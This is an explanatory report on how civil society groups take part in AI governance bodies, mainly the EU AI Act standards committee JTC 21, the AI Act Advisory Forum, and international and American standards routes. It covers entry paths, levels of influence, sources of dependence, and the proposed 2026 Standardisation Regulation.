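# Civil society in multistakeholder AI governance bodies: participation and independence

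## What these bodies do and what independence requires

Multistakeholder bodies are committees, forums and institutes in which governments, companies and civil society organisations take part in making rules or advising the officials who make them. In AI governance, they include the committees that write technical standards for the AI Act (the general AI law the EU adopted in 2024), the advisory forums and summits that governments convene, and the government institutes that test advanced models with outside help. A civil society organisation is a non-profit group independent of government and business, such as a consumer association, a trade union or a human rights group. A body's convenor is the institution that sets it up, chooses its members and receives its output.

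Civil society organisations are usually the poorest participants. Companies bring more staff and money and hold most of the information about the systems under discussion, while governments decide whom to invite. A small group that joins has to gain enough influence to bring about change while staying free to say publicly when none has happened.

### Committees, forums and institutes

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard law (statutes and regulations) from soft law (standards, certifications, codes of conduct and principles). Multistakeholder bodies mostly produce soft law, and its practical influence varies widely.

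Standards committees write technical documents that companies can choose to follow. The main European example in AI is JTC 21, a joint committee of two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Its experts join through their national standards organisations. If the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a legal advantage.

Advisory forums give opinions to a government or regulator. The AI Act Advisory Forum advises the Commission and the board of member states that oversees the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum's members met for the second time on 16 November 2026 and elected one co-chair for non-commercial views and one for commercial views. The Commission must consult the forum before it requests a standard, but the forum's advice is not binding. Summits work at a higher political level but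 have no binding force either. For example, the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 created no legal duties.

Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and develop methods for evaluating them. Canada launched one in November 2024 so that governments could understand and act on the risks of advanced AI. Outside groups contribute through research consortia and similar arrangements. An institute's test results are not legally binding, so their effect depends on whether a regulator or developer acts on them.

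### How a committee's text acquires legal force

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Since 1985, EU product laws have set essential requirements in general terms and left the technical detail to such standards. EN 18286, a standard for quality management systems, was the first to go through the full process for the AI Act, from law to standard and back to law, and is the easiest example to follow.

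1. Legislators set a general duty. Under Article 17 of the AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk AI system (one used in hiring, for example, or in policing) must run a quality management system.
2. The Commission asks the standards bodies for a text. It sent CEN and CENELEC a request in 2023 and an amended one in 2025. The list in the European Commission's published answers on AI standards has ten areas, from risk management and data quality to cybersecurity.
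3. Experts in JTC 21 draft. Commission officials attend as observers and advise on the law, without a vote and without writing text. Outsiders can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and the national standards organisations vote.
4. CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard. They did so for EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, by the dates that Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, gives. At this stage the text still has no legal effect.
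5. The Commission checks the text against the law and the request, and if satisfied it publishes the reference in the Official Journal. For EN 18286 it used Implementing Decision 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October 2026.
6. Companies that follow the cited standard enjoy a presumption of conformity. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, confirms that this presumption now covers Article 17.

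The Commission's check in the fifth step is very important. Adam Leon Smith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that standards bodies could in theory adopt a text that was "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". Only citation would give that text legal force.

Presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof. If a company that sells hiring software builds its quality system clause by clause on EN 18286, a regulator who doubts it must prove that the company falls short of Article 17, whereas a company that designs its own system, as it is free to do, must itself show that the system meets the law. Few compliance departments will choose the second option. Most of the market is therefore likely to treat the standard, which legislators did not write, as the working meaning of the article.

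Under the European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), an AI system that conforms to harmonised standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A company that fully complies with EN 18286, the quality management standard, has not thereby shown that its training data is of good quality, for example. An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to the legal requirements and so shows how far the presumption extends.

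This concerns critics mainly because the committee settles more than technical matters like file formats. In September 2025 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission oversees the AI standards. According to her office's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how high-risk systems should protect fundamental rights. Fourteen months later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she called for more openness in that work.

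Defining a single word can involve such a choice. The European Commission considered whether an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could be used for Article 17, and rejected it. One reason, which it gave in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudswoman, was that the standard and the AI Act define "risk" differently. ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty, while the AI Act treats it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could manage risk very well under the ISO definition without making the people its software rejects any safer.

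The committee's timetable has also delayed the law. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The delay was meant to allow time for harmonised standards and other support measures, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The Commission can write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or neglect fundamental rights, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

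The text stays private property throughout. DIN, the German standards organisation, sells its edition of EN 18286 from €149.80 (DIN, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice has held that cited harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission reads that ruling as covering only finished, cited standards, which leaves drafts and minutes unavailable to the public during the years when outsiders could still change the standard.

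### Four levels of influence

Committee members can have very different degrees of influence. The classic scale for this is the "ladder of citizen participation", published by the planner Sherry Arnstein in 1969, which has eight rungs from manipulation up to citizen control. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply it to AI and report that ordinary practice seldom goes beyond informing or consulting people. Four levels are enough to describe participation in a body that produces a document.

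*Being heard* means that a group can present its views to those who decide. Groups are heard when they comment in a public enquiry or advise through a forum, but the convenor doesn't have to change anything in response.

*Writing text* means that the group's own people draft clauses or amendments. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, had experts on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). That is ANEC's own account, published in a standards body's newsletter, and it does not identify which clauses the experts changed.

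*Voting* means that a group's consent counts towards the decision. In European standards work, national members hold the votes, so a consumer or labour group has to persuade the committee that sets each country's position.

*Objecting with effect* means that an objection stops the process or forces someone with authority to rule on it. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard, the European Parliament and the member states can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission must then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Civil society organisations have no such right and must persuade a government or the Parliament to object for them.

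These levels are not strictly ordered. A group can write part of a clause without having a vote on it, and a national delegation can vote on a text that none of its members worked on. One vote among thirty may also be worth less than a right to comment if the body has to answer each comment publicly, with reasons.

### Domination, defeat and capture

Domination exists when one member or interest group can decide the outcome, or block or punish others, without their agreement. A company that could force its wording through already dominates the committee, even if it has so far chosen not to, and the other members will write their proposals with that in mind.

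A lost vote does not by itself show that a committee lacks independence. Suppose a committee of twelve decides by simple majority, with four seats each for companies, governments and civil society. The civil society members oppose a clause and lose by eight votes to four. The companies had to persuade government members to win, and the governments may vote the other way on the next clause. Now suppose one of the companies secretly pays three of the four people in government seats as consultants. The companies then control seven of the twelve votes and need to persuade no one. The tally is again eight to four, so the losing side cannot tell from it whether the companies won through persuasion or secret payments.

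The example is invented, but JTC 21's document platform does show only one affiliation for each expert, the national organisation that appointed them. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudswoman's inquiry, argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission answered by citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it combines four different groups, leaves out who the independents' clients are, and doesn't measure who is able to settle an outcome.

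A body as a whole is captured when it comes to serve the interest it was set up to check. Domination can cause this, but a body can also drift into capture without a dominant member if all its members learned the subject in the same industry and take that industry's view of what is reasonable for granted. Voting rules can prevent domination but do little against shared assumptions, which is one reason to include members who do not hold them.

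### Three dependencies

A participant is independent if it can criticise without losing its seat, its funding or its access to information. A different person controls each of these, so each needs its own check.

Dependence on funders is the most familiar threat to independence. Its seriousness depends on who pays, what share of the budget the money makes up, and whether the payer can end it at will. The EU itself funds four groups to take part in standards work under Annex III of its Standardisation Regulation (unrelated to Annex III of the AI Act): ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, ECOS for the environment and SBS for small firms. SBS speaks for businesses, so it is not a civil society organisation in the sense used above. ANEC's operating grant averages €1.37 million a year for all its standards work. Without such money ANEC might not attend at all, but the Commission, which supplies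 it, also makes requests and approvals that ANEC may need to criticise. Disclosing such ties helps readers judge them but does not remove them. Faveri and colleagues, for instance, state that Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, paid for their report, and that they have no conflicts of interest.

Members also depend on the convenor when it appoints and dismisses them. The safeguards to look for are a fixed term, written grounds for removal, and a removal decision made by someone other than the official a member has criticised. The Advisory Forum is a mixed case because the Commission appoints its members, but the members elect their own co-chairs for two-year terms.

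Dependence on powerful members for information is the hardest kind to see from outside. A critic whose only source on a model is its developer can lose that source the first time the developer takes offence. One test is what the critic could still verify if the developer stopped answering questions. A group in a safety institute's project may be able to verify very little, regardless of who pays its salaries.

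While a participant may fail only one of these checks, a body can fail all three. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, describes the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building to coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. The companies fund it and hold the models. They say they based it on the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but Austin objects that a government agency oversees that body and none oversees theirs. An outside critic who joined would depend on the same companies for money, a seat and evidence.

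### The case for outside critics and the case for limits

One argument for including critics is that people who live with a system see failures that its makers miss. Mushkani and colleagues borrow this point from Jane Jacobs, who wrote in 1961 that expert planners harmed city neighbourhoods by disregarding what residents knew. The other argument is legitimacy, since people affected by a decision should have some say in it. Austin cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans would support independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. The poll is good evidence that the public wants independence from the companies, but not that it wants advocacy groups to write the standards.

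The Commission has argued for limits on technical grounds. It told the Ombudswoman that turning legal duties into specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that companies are the main users of the result. This is a sound reason to include engineers from industry, but it does not apply when the committee decides how much risk to job applicants is acceptable, because engineering skill does not settle that question.

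The objection that participation slows standards work is harder to dismiss, because late standards have already disrupted the AI Act's timetable and more participants can mean more comments to resolve. But when the Commission reviewed the JTC 21 drafts in February 2025, the main faults it found were in the level of detail, the overlap between standards, and their structure and scope. None of these points to consumer or labour groups. ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* that timely delivery matters and that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness.

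Sceptics also question the mandate of civil society organisations, which are unelected and some of which speak for few people besides their staff and donors. Companies are unelected too, so the objection gives no reason to prefer them. It does support leaving final decisions to an institution that answers to voters or courts. ANEC agrees with the sceptics on this point. It wants standards to follow political decisions and the Commission to keep final responsibility for them.

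Critics carry a risk of their own when they accept a seat, because their presence can make a body look more open than it is. Mushkani and colleagues use the term "participation-washing" for invitations that come without real decision-making power or follow-through. Whether a particular seat is of that kind depends on details that the invitation letter rarely covers:

1. Who can get in, by what route, and who can put them out again?
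2. Could one interest win, or block, without anyone else's vote?
3. Who writes the draft, and who decides which changes go into it?
4. Can outsiders see the members' affiliations, the minutes and the drafts while there is still time to act on them?
5. Who pays for participation, and which conflicts of interest must members declare?
6. What happens to a member who criticises the body, or a powerful participant, in public?
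7. Who rules on an objection, and what does a group lose by walking out?
8. Which words in the final text would be different if the critics had stayed at home?

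## Entering a standards committee

A consumer or labour group can take part in European AI standards work in four ways. It can join the committee that represents its country, work through one of the EU-funded Annex III organisations, apply for liaison status, or comment on a draft during public enquiry. None of these gives the group its own vote on the finished standard, but they differ in cost and in how much the group can shape the text.

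| Route | Who admits the group | Cost | Drafting and speaking | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National mirror committee | The national standards organisation | A fee in some countries; two to ten hours a month per standard | Yes, once the national organisation nominates the group's expert to JTC 21 | On the country's position only |
| Annex III organisation | ANEC, ETUC, ECOS or SBS | Staff time, partly covered by grants | Through the organisation's experts | None, but a formal opinion |
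| Liaison status | CEN and CENELEC | The group pays its own experts | Written contributions; mostly an observer in meetings | None |
| Public enquiry | Open to anyone | Reading one draft in about 12 weeks; a fee in some countries | Written comments | None |

### What each route gives

CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 countries: the 27 EU states, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, North Macedonia, Serbia and Turkey. In each country, a national mirror committee appoints experts to the European or international committee on the same subject and decides the country's vote. According to ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects*, a newcomer joins the AI mirror committee and then asks the national organisation to nominate its expert to JTC 21 or one of its working groups. A working group seat is more useful for changing wording, because the working groups write the text, while the full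 committee takes the main decisions about it. The national route can also lead to international AI standards work.

Some national organisations charge civil society groups to take part. *For a 'Standardisation Governance Act'* (2024), a joint paper by ANEC and BEUC, the European federation of consumer associations, calls for free access everywhere. A delegate to JTC 21 speaks for the national position, and companies usually have most of the votes in the mirror committee that decides that position. Drawing on interviews for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Galvagna reports in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) that national committees have disregarded consumer groups that missed too many meetings.

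The four Annex III organisations may join any CEN-CENELEC committee or working group without applying. Other groups can't easily get this status, because the Commission funds only one organisation for each interest, and that organisation needs mandates from groups in at least two-thirds of EU member states. None of the organisations at Galvagna's workshop met the condition. An outside group can instead share its knowledge with an organisation that already has the status. ANEC, for example, runs a Digital Society working group that briefs its experts in JTC 21.

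The Annex III organisations cannot vote on a draft, but they have a right of opinion, which lets them formally support or oppose it at enquiry or formal vote. CEN and CENELEC gave this right to the consumer, environmental and labour organisations and later extended it to SBS, according to ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025). An opposing opinion puts a warning on record before the national members decide.

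Liaison status suits larger networks. CEN and CENELEC require relevant expertise and representatives in at least four member countries. The representatives must be organisations or businesses, not individuals. Fewer than a quarter of the workshop participants whose organisations had relevant expertise but no part in JTC 21 met the representation requirement. Liaison organisations can see working documents and submit technical proposals and comments, but they cannot vote. Partner organisations, which have a related status, are also invited to general assemblies but cannot vote there.

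Anyone may comment during the public enquiry, but the comment goes to a national standards organisation, which decides whether to pass it on. ANEC and BEUC complain that some of these organisations hardly advertise enquiries and that some charge to read the draft. They recommend inviting commenters to the meeting that deals with their comments, where they could argue their case.

Groups can also join ETSI, the third official European standards organisation, or the engineers' association IEEE without a national nomination. But the Commission sent its request for AI standards only to CEN and CENELEC, so work in ETSI or IEEE can influence the AI Act standards only indirectly.

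On every route except the enquiry, the time required is likely to be a bigger burden than the fees. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented ETUC in JTC 21, told Galvagna that each standard took between two and ten hours a month, with the most work when experts were settling comments. A standard in a new field such as AI takes close to five years, so the total would be between 120 and 600 hours. ANEC estimated that following all the AI Act drafting would take three full-time experts, based on five working groups that could each meet a couple of times a week. ANEC was asking for more funding when it published that figure, but one person can't prepare for and attend ten meetings a week. A small group does better to pick one standard, or even one clause, and keep working on it.

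### One proposal from idea to vote

Suppose a Portuguese consumer association is worried that credit-scoring software wrongly refuses some applicants. It wants the risk management standard to require providers to measure wrongful refusals separately for each age group and record the results.

A civil society organisation has its best opportunity to influence a standard before drafting begins. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, describes how the Commission consults stakeholders on its draft request to the standards bodies, revises it and needs the member states' approval. The Commission consults the Annex III organisations directly at this stage. If the request covers wrongful refusals, the committee has to address them. The Commission made two requests for the AI Act, so this opportunity came twice.

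The association then has to bring its clause to Working Group 2, which drafts the risk management standard. It can seek a national nomination for its own expert or give the wording to ANEC's expert. The working group seeks consensus, which in standards work means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important interest. If software companies object that many lenders lack reliable data on age, the expert might limit the duty to providers that lawfully hold such data. Joining early helps, because Saint-Aubin found that experts disregarded people who joined only for the important later stages.

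If the companies still object and the group leaves the clause out, the association can try again at public enquiry, this time submitting exact replacement wording through the Portuguese standards organisation. The mirror committee decides whether to send it on as a Portuguese comment. Sister associations in other countries can file the same comment at home, and ANEC can submit it directly. For this stage, ANEC has prepared a checklist for civil society groups to check AI Act drafts against fundamental rights. A clause that several national members support is much harder to dismiss than one from a single consumer group, because those members will vote on the text.

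The working group goes through the comments and changes the draft where it agrees. ANEC's expert can argue for the clause at its meetings, but the Portuguese association can do so only if it has a nominated expert in the group. Commenting therefore works best when combined with another route.

In the formal vote, national members cast weighted votes on the entire standard. Since July 2023, only members from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) have decided on standards that the Commission requested. The association can ask its mirror committee to vote against the standard, but few delegations will reject a finished standard over one omission. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted an accelerated procedure that shortens the last steps for delayed AI standards, which makes the enquiry even more important for those standards.

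### Barriers in 2023 and changes since

Galvagna's study is the most detailed account of how these routes worked in practice, but it is now dated. It rests on a small number of interviews and a workshop in which few participants knew enough about standards to contribute confidently. At the time, JTC 21 had not finished any AI Act standard, so several of the examples come from other fields.

Some civil society participants report having little effect on the text of standards. Saint-Aubin commented on a 60-page standard and found ETUC's suggestions in a single footnote. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC recalled that six years of work on a standard changed one line. But David Filip, who led an international working group on trustworthy AI, said even industry experts were lucky to see one to three lines of their own in a final text. Participants can also influence what a group decides to write about,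 which line counts don't measure. Filip credited Saint-Aubin with helping to shape his group's roadmap. In an IEEE group on algorithmic bias, participants without computer science backgrounds prompted annexes on cultural differences and on the law in different jurisdictions.

Two product standards illustrate conflicts between safety and cost. For an international standard on the surface temperature of household appliances, ANEC brought evidence from burns hospitals that the existing limits were unsafe. Industry representatives preferred to keep those limits, in Giovannini's view because safer materials cost more. For a European lift standard, a group made up mainly of five large manufacturers chose a colour contrast for the buttons that was too low for people with poor sight, and the Commission declined to cite the standard.

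Many organisations were also uninterested. Giovannini asked a coalition of fifteen groups working on AI policy how to reword the Act's vague requirements, but received no answer. Saint-Aubin found that national unions cared more about standards with visible effects at work, such as those on health and safety. Funding alone would not have solved this, because few people understood both AI and standards procedure and also wanted to represent the public interest.

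Since then, civil society has gained a firmer position inside JTC 21. In January 2023, shortly before Galvagna's study appeared, the committee had created an Inclusiveness task group, which ETUC and SBS had proposed. ETUC has chaired the group from the beginning, and an ANEC representative later became co-chair. It meets monthly, and its participants include the European Commission, SBS, some civil society organisations and a few companies. It moved from Working Group 2 to Working Group 1, the committee's strategic advisory group, because inclusiveness concerned all the committee's work. The group has helped publish a public newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers by the time of the Commission's account in early 2026. It also ran the 2025 questionnaire on who the committee's experts are and proposed measures to improve the balance among them. Those proposals are on CEN-CENELEC's closed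 platform, so the public can't tell which of them the committee adopted.

ANEC now has experts in every working group. In 2023, Saint-Aubin said that even the Annex III organisations lacked the staff for that. With money from the European AI & Society Fund, ANEC also formed a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, who trained in Brussels in April 2025. They can work in their national committees as well as through ANEC, which addresses the weakest point in the system.

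The most senior post went to SBS, the small-business organisation, which convenes Working Group 2, the group that produces the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. A convenor runs the discussion and can influence its order and pace, but must seek agreement and can't impose a text. Small firms may want simple, cheap rules while consumer groups want demanding ones, so SBS's appointment does not necessarily benefit civil society.

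Galvagna's interviewees could name only one liaison organisation in JTC 21, the AI auditing group ForHumanity. The Commission now lists the children's rights group 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit as active civil society organisations, although Equinet is a network of public equality bodies. ECOS mostly monitors the AI work without joining the technical discussion.

The formal rules have changed far less than the number of participants. Annex III still has no category for organisations devoted to privacy or discrimination. Access to national standards bodies also remains uneven. ECOS cites a peer review that found 57 per cent of these bodies permanently included small-business and societal representatives in governing or advisory bodies, while 27 per cent had no such measures. The Commission's June 2025 evaluation still listed long procedures, cost, governance rules and lack of skills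 among the obstacles to participation.

### The international committee

International AI standards come from SC 42, a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint committee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. National bodies hold the votes, as in Europe, and a group can enter through its national mirror committee or apply for a liaison. The joint ISO/IEC Directives provide three categories of liaison. A category A organisation contributes to the work of a whole committee or subcommittee, receives its documents, attends its meetings and may nominate experts to working groups. Category B is for intergovernmental organisations that want to stay informed. Category C organisations take part in a particular working group.

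European groups lose several advantages at the international level. An Annex III organisation that could enter JTC 21 by right must apply separately to each international committee, whose national members vote on the application. The Directives set no deadline for processing applications, and a slow vote can make the applicant miss the commenting stage. ECOS reports that some ISO and IEC committees have rejected applications from ECOS, ETUC and SBS. Other committees have accepted such groups. ANEC had 25 ISO liaisons in January 2025, 23 of them in category A, but ETUC had none in IEC.

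An accepted organisation can comment but has no right of opinion. Meetings may take place anywhere in the world, and attending them is expensive for groups that have no product sales to recover the cost. According to ISO's own data, consumer interests made up under 1 per cent of the stakeholders in its technical bodies.

In June 2023, 34.4 per cent of CEN's standards and 74.4 per cent of CENELEC's originated in ISO and IEC respectively. When Europe adopts an international text, the Annex III organisations can comment at the European enquiry, but by then the international experts have already reached consensus, and the organisations cannot defend their comments in the ISO/IEC meeting that settles them. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management therefore incidentally helped consumer groups by keeping the drafting of EN 18286 in a European committee where ANEC had a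 right to sit.

### The American route

Private organisations write most standards in the United States. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), itself a private non-profit, accredits developers and represents the country at ISO. INCITS, the accredited developer for information technology, has an AI committee that prepares the American position for SC 42.

ANSI's *Essential Requirements*, the rules for accredited developers, open participation to anyone directly and materially affected by a standard and forbid undue financial barriers. Developers may still charge fees, and INCITS does. A civil society organisation that pays and attends can vote on the text, which no such organisation can do at CEN-CENELEC. Non-members can comment during public review, and the developer must consider and answer their objections. A vote may still change little on a committee made up mostly of company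 engineers, and the US has no equivalent of the EU's Annex III system to guarantee consumer or labour groups a place or funding.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency without regulatory powers, offers a cheaper way to take part in standards work. It wrote its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, using workshops and public comments on successive drafts. Commenting was free, but NIST staff decided the wording. In 2025 the agency started a pilot project on "zero drafts", in which it collects public input, writes a preliminary standard and offers it to a private standards developer. An outside group can thus contribute before the companies on a committee have their own text to defend.

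### Whether rights questions belong in standards

Even if civil society had better access, it would still be disputed whether a standards committee should decide what counts as discrimination. ANEC and BEUC say it should not. They want EU law to bar harmonised standards from defining or interpreting ethical values or the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and from covering religion, ideology or relations between employers and unions. Under their proposal, legislators would have to make a law's requirements precise before anyone requested standards for it, and a board within the Commission would check that they had.

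The AI Act requires providers to examine training data for possible biases but does not define bias. James Davenport, a British expert in JTC 21, explained the difficulty to Galvagna using the example of hiring software. If 80 men and 20 women apply for a job and the software shortlists five of each, a woman has a 25 per cent chance of being shortlisted and a man about 6 per cent. If it shortlists eight men and two women, in proportion to the applicants, everyone has a 10 per cent chance. The software has to produce one of these lists, but Davenport knew of no EU or British law specifying which was right.

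In 2023, the experts in JTC 21 mostly shared ANEC's reluctance. Ansgar Koene, another British delegate, said that they "dance around" terms such as an appropriate level of accuracy because nobody had authorised them to set social norms. They planned to standardise procedures and documentation and leave the thresholds to public authorities. But when the committee declines to choose a rule, the company that sells the hiring software has to choose one, not legislators. A purely procedural standard may require only that the company consider the question and record its answer.

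The Commission replies that it reviews the finished standard before citing it, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. It reported that consultants who assessed draft harmonised standards between 2016 and 2020 gave a positive verdict in only 27.58 per cent of cases. For the AI standards, the Commission uses its own staff from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre instead of consultants.

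The checklist is less helpful with the shortlist, where two of its criteria conflict. A standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements, but it should also leave no room for arbitrary choices. Picking one of Davenport's lists would interpret the law, and picking neither would leave the choice to the provider. The Commission describes its in-house expertise as technical knowledge of AI and standardisation. ANEC wants a permanent team that also has legal, consumer and accessibility specialists, which seems reasonable if the Commission's review is to be the main safeguard for rights. The Commission also says that it may not interfere with technical content once a standard meets its legal objectives, which leaves the committee considerable freedom.

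ANEC still helps to write standards whose scope it wants to restrict, and it has good reason to, because even procedural clauses affect rights. In Giovannini's example, a standard on record-keeping can determine whether someone harmed by an AI system has the evidence to seek a remedy. ANEC and BEUC accept that the line between technical and legal questions can be fine and that standards will never be free of social issues. A ban on defining rights would still leave the committee with some hard cases, but it would give a consumer expert grounds to object when a draft sets how much unequal treatment is acceptable. Someone else would then have to set that limit, and Galvagna suggested that the Commission could do so in common specifications.

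### The proposal of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation to replace the 2012 one. The Parliament and the Council of member states still have to agree to it, so it may come too late for much of JTC 21's current work.

The Brussels Times reports that the proposal would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities take part, and would add transparency and accountability requirements. The existing Regulation already requires the European bodies to "encourage and facilitate" participation, and ANEC and BEUC regard the outcome as marginal, so a stronger duty will need some way of measuring compliance. Eunews mentions performance indicators and real-time monitoring on a digital platform, and reports that national bodies would have to cut the cost of participation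 for small firms. Consumer and human rights groups have at least as strong a claim to lower costs.

The other aim is to produce standards faster. The Commission estimates that binding deadlines and simpler procedures would reduce the average time for a standard from six years to four. It could use common specifications as a fallback, accept external technical specifications under set conditions, and let companies use interim documents to support a claim of conformity until the full standard is finished. For urgent or highly specialised needs, it could also send requests to other standards developers after consulting the European standards bodies.

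Each of these alternatives could bypass the routes that consumer groups have spent years learning. ANEC's right to join a CEN-CENELEC working group does not help it if another organisation writes the text, unless the final law carries the right over. Common specifications raise the same problem. They would return choices about rights to a public institution, as ANEC wants, but Kommerskollegium finds the drafting procedure unclear and calls for safeguards on their use. Civil society organisations should therefore press for an enquiry and a right to comment on common specifications too.

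Before the Commission published the text, ANEC asked for focused amendments, stable funding for the Annex III organisations and national arrangements that support participation. It wanted alternatives to full standards only as a last resort and with all stakeholders involved. OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, is more enthusiastic. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on the organisation's behalf and expects open-source communities to gain easier access.

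In a joint statement carried by EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SBS and two allied associations of small businesses approve of the proposal's general framework for participation but fear that its wording would limit their representatives to standards that the Commission requests in support of EU law. If the same limit applied to ANEC and ETUC, they could lose their place in work on the many standards that companies initiate. The small-business associations also warn that free public access to cited standards will cost the standardisation system money, and say this should not come out of the support for their experts. On 3 December they followed up with SBS, SMEunited and EBC's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which calls for stronger representation of small firms.

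Larger companies had objected to parts of this approach in advance. Industry associations opposed an earlier plan in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the Commission’s proposal on Common Specifications* (2025), saying it would create a parallel structure and weaken the partnership between public authorities and industry. A few months later, DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's association, argued in *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025) that the main problems, including slow citation, lay in how the existing Regulation had worked in practice and not in the Regulation itself. Consumer groups, small firms and large companies thus all want common specifications kept as a last resort, though companies have the most to lose from them because they send most of the experts who write the standards.

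## Getting a seat in advisory forums, summits and United Nations bodies

The convenor usually decides who takes part in advisory forums, summits and United Nations bodies. This makes a seat harder to plan for than one on a standards committee, where groups can look up the entry rules in advance. Groups that get in often depend on the same convenor to keep their seats, so the selection method affects their independence as well as their access.

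### Who chooses the members

Convenors fill seats by picking individuals, picking organisations, or letting a constituency such as the trade unions choose its own representatives. The European Commission used the first two methods on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 individual experts, who concentrate on general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots), and the AI Act Advisory Forum, for which organisations had applied.

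Members of the Scientific Panel speak for themselves, so no employer has the right to tell them what to advise. The European Commission wanted people with a doctorate or equivalent experience who were independent of any AI provider. These criteria suit a researcher at a non-profit but make entry hard for someone whose knowledge comes from representing warehouse workers. Once appointed, experts depend heavily on the Commission, which reserved the right in its call for candidates to dismiss members who can no longer contribute effectively, who lose their independence, or who in its own opinion break their duty of professional secrecy (European Commission, 2025). The Commission also chooses the replacement, so if a critic has to leave, no outside organisation can name a successor.

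Organisations' seats are a little more secure. The European Commission's *Horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) also cover advisory bodies created by EU legislation, unless the legislation provides otherwise. Under these rules, an organisation nominates its own representative. Officials can refuse a nominee they consider inappropriate, but they must justify the refusal by the published requirements and ask for another name. The organisation therefore keeps its seat after a dispute over its representative. The representative is less secure, because a director who wants to avoid conflict can send a milder colleague instead.

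An organisation can still lose its seat. The department that runs the group can stop inviting a member that it believes has broken professional secrecy, or, on a vaguer test, one that can no longer contribute effectively. The officials whom an organisation criticises may therefore also decide whether it stays.

A constituency's own delegate is the most independent of the convenor. ETUC, the trade union organisation, chooses its experts in JTC 21 without the Commission's approval. But the delegate has to defend the position the unions have agreed, even when she thinks it is wrong. Someone also has to decide which constituencies exist. EU standards law has no category for privacy or discrimination, so groups in those fields can't send a delegate. The 2016 rules also allow a mixed method, in which several organisations with a common interest propose one person and the Commission can appoint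 that person to speak for all of them. This would suit small groups that can't each spare a member of staff.

### How the Commission filled the Advisory Forum

According to *Article 67*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the AI Act, the Forum's membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, small and larger firms. The article sets no numbers and has no separate requirement for civil society, which shares the non-commercial side with universities. The Commission appoints the members from "stakeholders with recognised expertise in the field of AI" for two years, which can be extended to four at most.

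The call for applications to the AI Act Advisory Forum opened on 17 July 2025 and closed on 14 September, according to CADE's *European Commission opens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum* (2025). The call invited organisations with a record of work on AI to apply for unpaid seats. Applicants then waited more than eight months for a result.

In April 2026, thirty organisations and five individuals complained to the head of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act. The signatories of Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* include Amnesty International, the consumer federation BEUC and the European Disability Forum. They said the AI Office had not given them enough information about the timetable for the Advisory Forum, despite several requests. They argued that without it, a group needed established networks and a base close to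 Brussels to contribute effectively, and that organisations with uncertain funding can't keep staff free for a body that has no starting date.

The European Commission chose the Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications. Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*, a Czech news report, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI among them, along with Bosch, Philips and the trade association DIGITALEUROPE. The only Czech member is Lukáš Benzl, who chairs the country's AI association and says he will represent its members and the Czech AI sector. No Czech organisation in the Forum represents groups such as patients or tenants.

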